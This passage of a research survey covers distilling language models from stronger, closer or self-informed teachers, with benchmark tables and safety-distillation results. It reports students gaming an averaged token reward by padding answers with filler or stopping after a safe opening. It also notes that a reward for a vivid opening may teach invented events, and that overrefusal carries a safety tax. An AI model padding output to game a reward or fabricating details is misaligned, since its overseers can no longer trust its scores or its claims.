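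A consistency weight measures how typical an answer is of the policy. It is based on the average log-probability per token, adjusted for how certain the policy is at each token, and is close to 1 for the policy's own text. The reward and consistency figures below are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Answers in the pairs | Mean reward | Consistency | Gemma: AlpacaEval | Gemma: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard |
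|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 47.9 | 41.1 | 22.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| The policy's | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen's opening, policy's continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 50.6 | 37.9 |
| Qwen's, rewritten by the policy | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 | – | – |

When Gemma's answers began with a few tokens from Qwen, they gained most of the reward advantage of Qwen's complete answers and lost almost no consistency. Openings of 2 to 10 tokens worked best. With Athene-70B as the stronger model, Gemma scored 70.1 on AlpacaEval when trained with Athene's openings and 57.2 when trained with its complete answers. Part of the method's advantage over self-sampled pairs may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for its best learning rate and opening length but used another team's recommended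 settings for self-sampled pairs.

One example shows how so few tokens can change an answer. A prompt asks for a specific event, and the policy on its own declines to give one. Given the opening "A few years ago", it describes an event in detail and earns a higher reward. The event may well be invented, so rewarding it could teach the model to make things up. Both benchmarks rely on a model's judgment, so they might not penalize this.

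An opening can change the direction of an answer, but the policy still has to generate the facts and reasoning that follow. The policy may also not learn to write such openings itself. If both answers in a pair begin with the same tokens, the probabilities of those tokens cancel in the DPO loss, so the policy learns only how to continue from them.

Reinforcement learning researchers use longer openings for problems the policy can't solve alone. If an opening from a correct solution raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 8% to 83%. *POPE* (2026) gives the policy a short opening from a correct solution, often human-written, and trains it on its own attempts to continue. SFT on the complete solutions had made the model memorize them and explore less in later training.

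*Max Out GRPO Signal* adjusts the length of the opening for each problem so that about half of the attempts succeed, and shortens it as the policy improves. Qwen3-1.7B trained this way kept improving on hard math problems, given without any opening, after ordinary GRPO had leveled off.

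## A stronger teacher that scores the student's own answers

A stronger model can also teach through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the whole response and the teacher gives a probability for each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student never has to copy an answer it would not have written, which should solve much of the problem with out-of-reach responses. But in several experiments from 2026, the stronger of two teachers produced the worse student.

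### Reverse KL on the student's own text

At each position, both models see the same prompt and the same text so far, all of it written by the student. The usual loss adds up the reverse KL divergence over all positions:

L = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here t is the position, v runs over the possible next tokens, p is the student's probability, and q is the teacher's. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, and forward KL weights it by the teacher's.

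Suppose the student is writing a chatty answer about Mont Blanc and has reached "so water there boils at about". It gives "84" a probability of 0.2 and "94" a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.2 log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. If the student moves to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to 0.31. Many implementations compute a reward only for the token the student sampled. The reward is log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's, which gives −2.08 for "94" and +1.50 for "84" before the student moves.

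The correction comes at a point the student reaches in its own answer. SFT on the teacher's terse answer would instead train the student to continue text it would never have started. But the teacher also scores the student's chatty opening, and if the teacher would rarely open that way, the loss pushes the student away from its own style.

Reach still matters in another way. The table shows how strongly one update raises the student's score for "84" in this example.

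| Student's probability for "84" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.90 |

Reverse KL barely moves a token that the student almost never considers, however much the teacher favors it.

### Origin and revival

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) wanted to fix a mismatch in ordinary distillation. The student trains on fixed text but must later continue its own text, where an early mistake can lead it into contexts it never saw in training. They distilled a T5 model of about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 to 800 million. Training on student-written text improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. They used forward KL as the basic loss and reverse KL as an option, and which worked better depended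 on the task. The students had already been through SFT, because the method needs student text good enough for the teacher to give useful feedback on.

The method drew wide attention in October 2025, when the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published the post *On-Policy Distillation*. The lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 400,000 answers from QwQ-32B, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab estimated that reaching 70% with SFT alone would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. It used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because that worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B.

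The lab also gave an example of the scoring. A question about ice cubes in a frying pan has the answer zero, because they melt, but the student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning but did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. The scores therefore measure how plausible a token is in its context, not whether it is correct.

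*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers report using such methods.

### A closer teacher against a higher-scoring one

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for a student model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The teachers had broadly similar scores in mathematics. One was the standard Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. The other was Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO, which scored somewhat lower but, like the student, had never been through the standard post-training. The student learned more from the lower-scoring teacher.

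They measured closeness by listing each model's most probable next tokens at every position in the student's text and computing the share that appeared in both lists. The GRPO teacher started with the higher overlap. The two overlaps later converged, but the difference in the students' accuracy remained.

A second comparison used R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, as the student. One teacher was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to this teacher, and overlap rose from about 72% to 91%. The other teacher, R1-Distill-7B, scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but the student did not improve and overlap stagnated.

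Li and colleagues argue that the student had nothing new to learn from the 7B model because both had been trained on the same data. The student did improve when the teacher was a version of the 7B model with further reinforcement learning. They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. When the teacher was its own earlier version, its score fell almost exactly to what it had been before reinforcement learning. Its score fell to about the same level with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model had outscored it. The student had adopted its teacher's way of reasoning and lost its gains from reinforcement learning.

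So a teacher has to be close to the student and also know something new. A developer can measure the teacher's overlap with the student before training, but Li and colleagues offer no comparable measure of new knowledge, so it is easier to use the second condition to explain a failure than to predict one.

They propose two fixes. The first is to run SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before on-policy distillation, which raised both the initial overlap and the final scores. The comparison run had no such stage, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. This fix also means training on teacher-written text again, although the student was a pretrained model with little reasoning style of its own to lose. The second fix is to use prompts from the teacher's own training. Just matching the prompt's wording to the teacher's training format helped, but using the same problems made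 the student's outputs much less varied, so they advise mixing in other prompts.

Training also became unstable when responses reached 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, and worked best with responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000. Having the teacher take over a student's solution after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 points, but taking over after 16,000 raised it by only 2, presumably because the text had drifted too far from anything the teacher would write.

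### Whether the scores separate right from wrong

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of a teacher. Each of the student's answers gets a score, which is the average of log(q/p) over its tokens. The teacher's informativeness is the mean score of correct answers minus the mean score of incorrect ones. If correct answers average −0.2 and incorrect ones −0.5, informativeness is +0.3. A negative value means the teacher's scores favor wrong answers.

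The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which scored 4.5 before training and 22.4 after GRPO without a teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student, ordinary loss | Student, clipped rewards | Student, compressed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B after GRPO | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

The stronger teacher gave worse results in every column of the results table, but by only 1.4 points with the ordinary loss and 0.5 with clipping. Wang and colleagues describe its student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but their table lists scores of 9.4 to 13.5. The student still improved more with this teacher than with GRPO alone.

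This 4B teacher started from the standard post-trained Qwen3-4B, whereas Li and colleagues' successful 4B teacher started from a pretrained model, as the student did. The two results are compatible if success depends on how close the teacher is to the student.

Informativeness stayed negative for the 4B teacher. For the 1.7B teacher it began negative and later rose above zero, so an early reading would not have identified the better teacher. Li and colleagues' failed 7B teacher is a harder case for the measure. They calculated that a correct answer would outscore an incorrect one 75% of the time with the 7B teacher and 73% of the time with the successful one. A teacher can evidently score correct answers higher and still not improve the student. They suggest, but have not tested, that the 7B teacher's signals at different tokens conflict and cancel out.

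When the student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the order reversed. With clipped rewards, its average on four contests rose from 8.7 to 34.4 with the 4B teacher and to 33.4 with the 1.7B teacher. The 1.7B teacher also averages 33.4, so its student matched it. The 4B teacher averages 54.0, about 20 points above its student.

The two altered losses, clipping and compression, address a different fault. Because training averages the rewards over an answer's tokens, the student can improve its average without reasoning any better. If 100 tokens of bad reasoning average −0.5, adding 900 neutral filler tokens brings the average to −0.05. Some students padded their answers like this, while others learned to stop after a safe opening sentence. Clipping caps extreme rewards, and compression replaces a reward x with sign(x) log(1 + |x|), so that −8 becomes −2.2. Clipping worked better with the more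 distant teacher, perhaps because its extreme scores were mostly noise.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that on-policy distillation does not extend what a student can do. The trained models were clearly ahead with up to 64 attempts per problem, but the untrained model nearly caught up at 1,024 attempts. This is consistent with reverse KL pushing only weakly on rare tokens. However, such tests can overstate the untrained model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

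In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues found that reverse KL also makes outputs less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is unsure. They added forward KL to the loss to counter this.

*Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the trade-off theoretically by splitting a student's shortfall from an ideal policy into the teacher's own shortfall and the gap between teacher and student. If the ideal score is 100, a teacher at 80 whose student reaches 50 leaves a shortfall of 20 + 30 = 50, while a weaker teacher at 70 whose student reaches 65 leaves 30 + 5 = 35. The paper's method chooses between two teachers at each token, for instance by picking the one whose probabilities are closer to the student's. On some tasks, it raised the chance of success within several attempts by 10 points or more over ordinary on-policy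 distillation.

### The same teachers with different text

None of these comparisons shows how much it matters that the student writes the text. Chang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (November 2026), using a model that handles images and text. They created the student by averaging the parameter changes of five specialist models, then used the same specialists as its teachers. The student's average score over 19 benchmarks rose from 67.6 to 69.8 when it trained on its own responses, and to 68.6 when it trained on fixed responses from the teachers.

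The difference of 1.2 points is small, though well above the 0.1 by which repeated evaluations of the same model varied. Most settings had only one training run. The student was a blend of its teachers, so their text was probably close to its own, and a more distant teacher might make a larger difference. Using more of the teacher's output in the loss helped by a similar amount. In a separate implementation, comparing all the token probabilities gave 69.4, and scoring only the sampled token gave 68.1. Chang and colleagues also cite a study of text-only specialists in which well-tuned training on teacher-written text did as well as the on-policy method.

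### The same model with extra information

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself with something extra in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Although the two are the same model, the extra information changes how the teacher reasons. In *TeachBack*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve 256 mathematics problems with different amounts of help.

| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens |
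|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 7,459 |
| Last half of a solution, as optional notes | 88.3% | 3,606 |
| Full solution | 99.1% | 1,314 |

This is the shortcut that Huang and colleagues warned of: a model that can see the solution skips the work of finding it.

TeachBack, published in October 2026, turns this setup into preference pairs. For each problem, the model writes one answer with notes and one without. A DPO-style loss trains the model to prefer the answer written with notes when the prompt is plain, and the answer written without them when the prompt includes the notes. The second preference is there so that the informed copy learns to reason at greater length. Ji and colleagues varied its weight in 300-step runs on Qwen3-1.7B.

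| Weight of the reversed preference | Average on three mathematics contests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 |
| 0.25 | 47.5 |
| 0.75 | 54.0 |
| 1 | 54.0 |

The untrained model averaged 53.2 in the main experiments, so preferring only the better-informed answer seems to have lowered the score by about eight points, even though the same model wrote both answers. One likely cause is that the student learned to cut its reasoning short, since its answers shrank from about 6,600 tokens to 6,000. The drop cannot be due to pairs losing their weight too early, because the loss averages log-probabilities per token and uses β = 0.1, which keeps the weight near one half throughout.

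The reversed preference alone did as well as the mixture, so these final scores give no evidence that the student learned anything from being trained to prefer the better-informed answers. Ji and colleagues favor the mixture because it had the highest peak and the best average during training. In the main experiments, TeachBack raised the 1.7B model from 53.2 to 57.5, the 4B from 75.4 to 77.6 and the 8B from 77.4 to 79.9. Ordinary self-distillation gave 52.4, 76.0 and 77.6, respectively.

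### Tests on alignment goals

Nearly all the evidence on which teachers suit which students comes from mathematics. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics, while TeachBack also tested logic puzzles, and Wei and colleagues also tested code and visual reasoning. *PolicyAlign* (June 2026), which gives the teacher a written safety policy as extra information, still described on-policy distillation for safety as underexplored.

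Two studies applied this method to factual consistency and instruction following. Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with a reward for factual consistency, and their student's summaries became more consistent with the source than those of its teacher, a model twelve times as large. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with chat data, which lowered its score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model raised the score to 83%, and the student kept its new knowledge.

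Work on refusals has mostly used self-distillation. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the teacher gets safety instructions for harmful prompts and instructions to be helpful for harmless ones, so that the student does not learn to refuse everything. *EOPSA* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this kind of training. Once a student has started to comply with a harmful request, the teacher's corrections weaken later in the response. The safety guidelines also change the teacher's style, so many of the updates affect tokens unrelated to safety. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) points out that the teacher's extra information can be a correct solution in mathematics, but is itself an interpretation when the task is to judge the risk of an image and a request. A wrong interpretation would teach the student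 a wrong boundary.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison on a safety goal. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned safe behavior during pretraining, and the student was an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it on harmless arithmetic problems, which often weakens safety training.

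| Model | Complies before arithmetic | Complies after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| Student, teacher-written text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
| Student, its own text | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |

The two distilled students looked equally safe before the arithmetic, so a standard evaluation would have missed the difference. The student that learned from its own text kept most of its safety, although its teacher was far weaker in general ability and did little better than chance on MMLU. Using the student's own text was not enough by itself, since harmful compliance rose to 15.8% when the teacher had only ordinary safety training.

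The two distilled students were also trained with different losses, reverse KL on student-written text and forward KL on teacher-written text, so who wrote the text may not explain the whole difference. For Llama-3-8B, a larger student from another family, the method lowered harmful compliance after the arithmetic from 16.7% to 11.9%. The advantage disappeared when at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher, so they could not test whether a more capable one would teach the student more.
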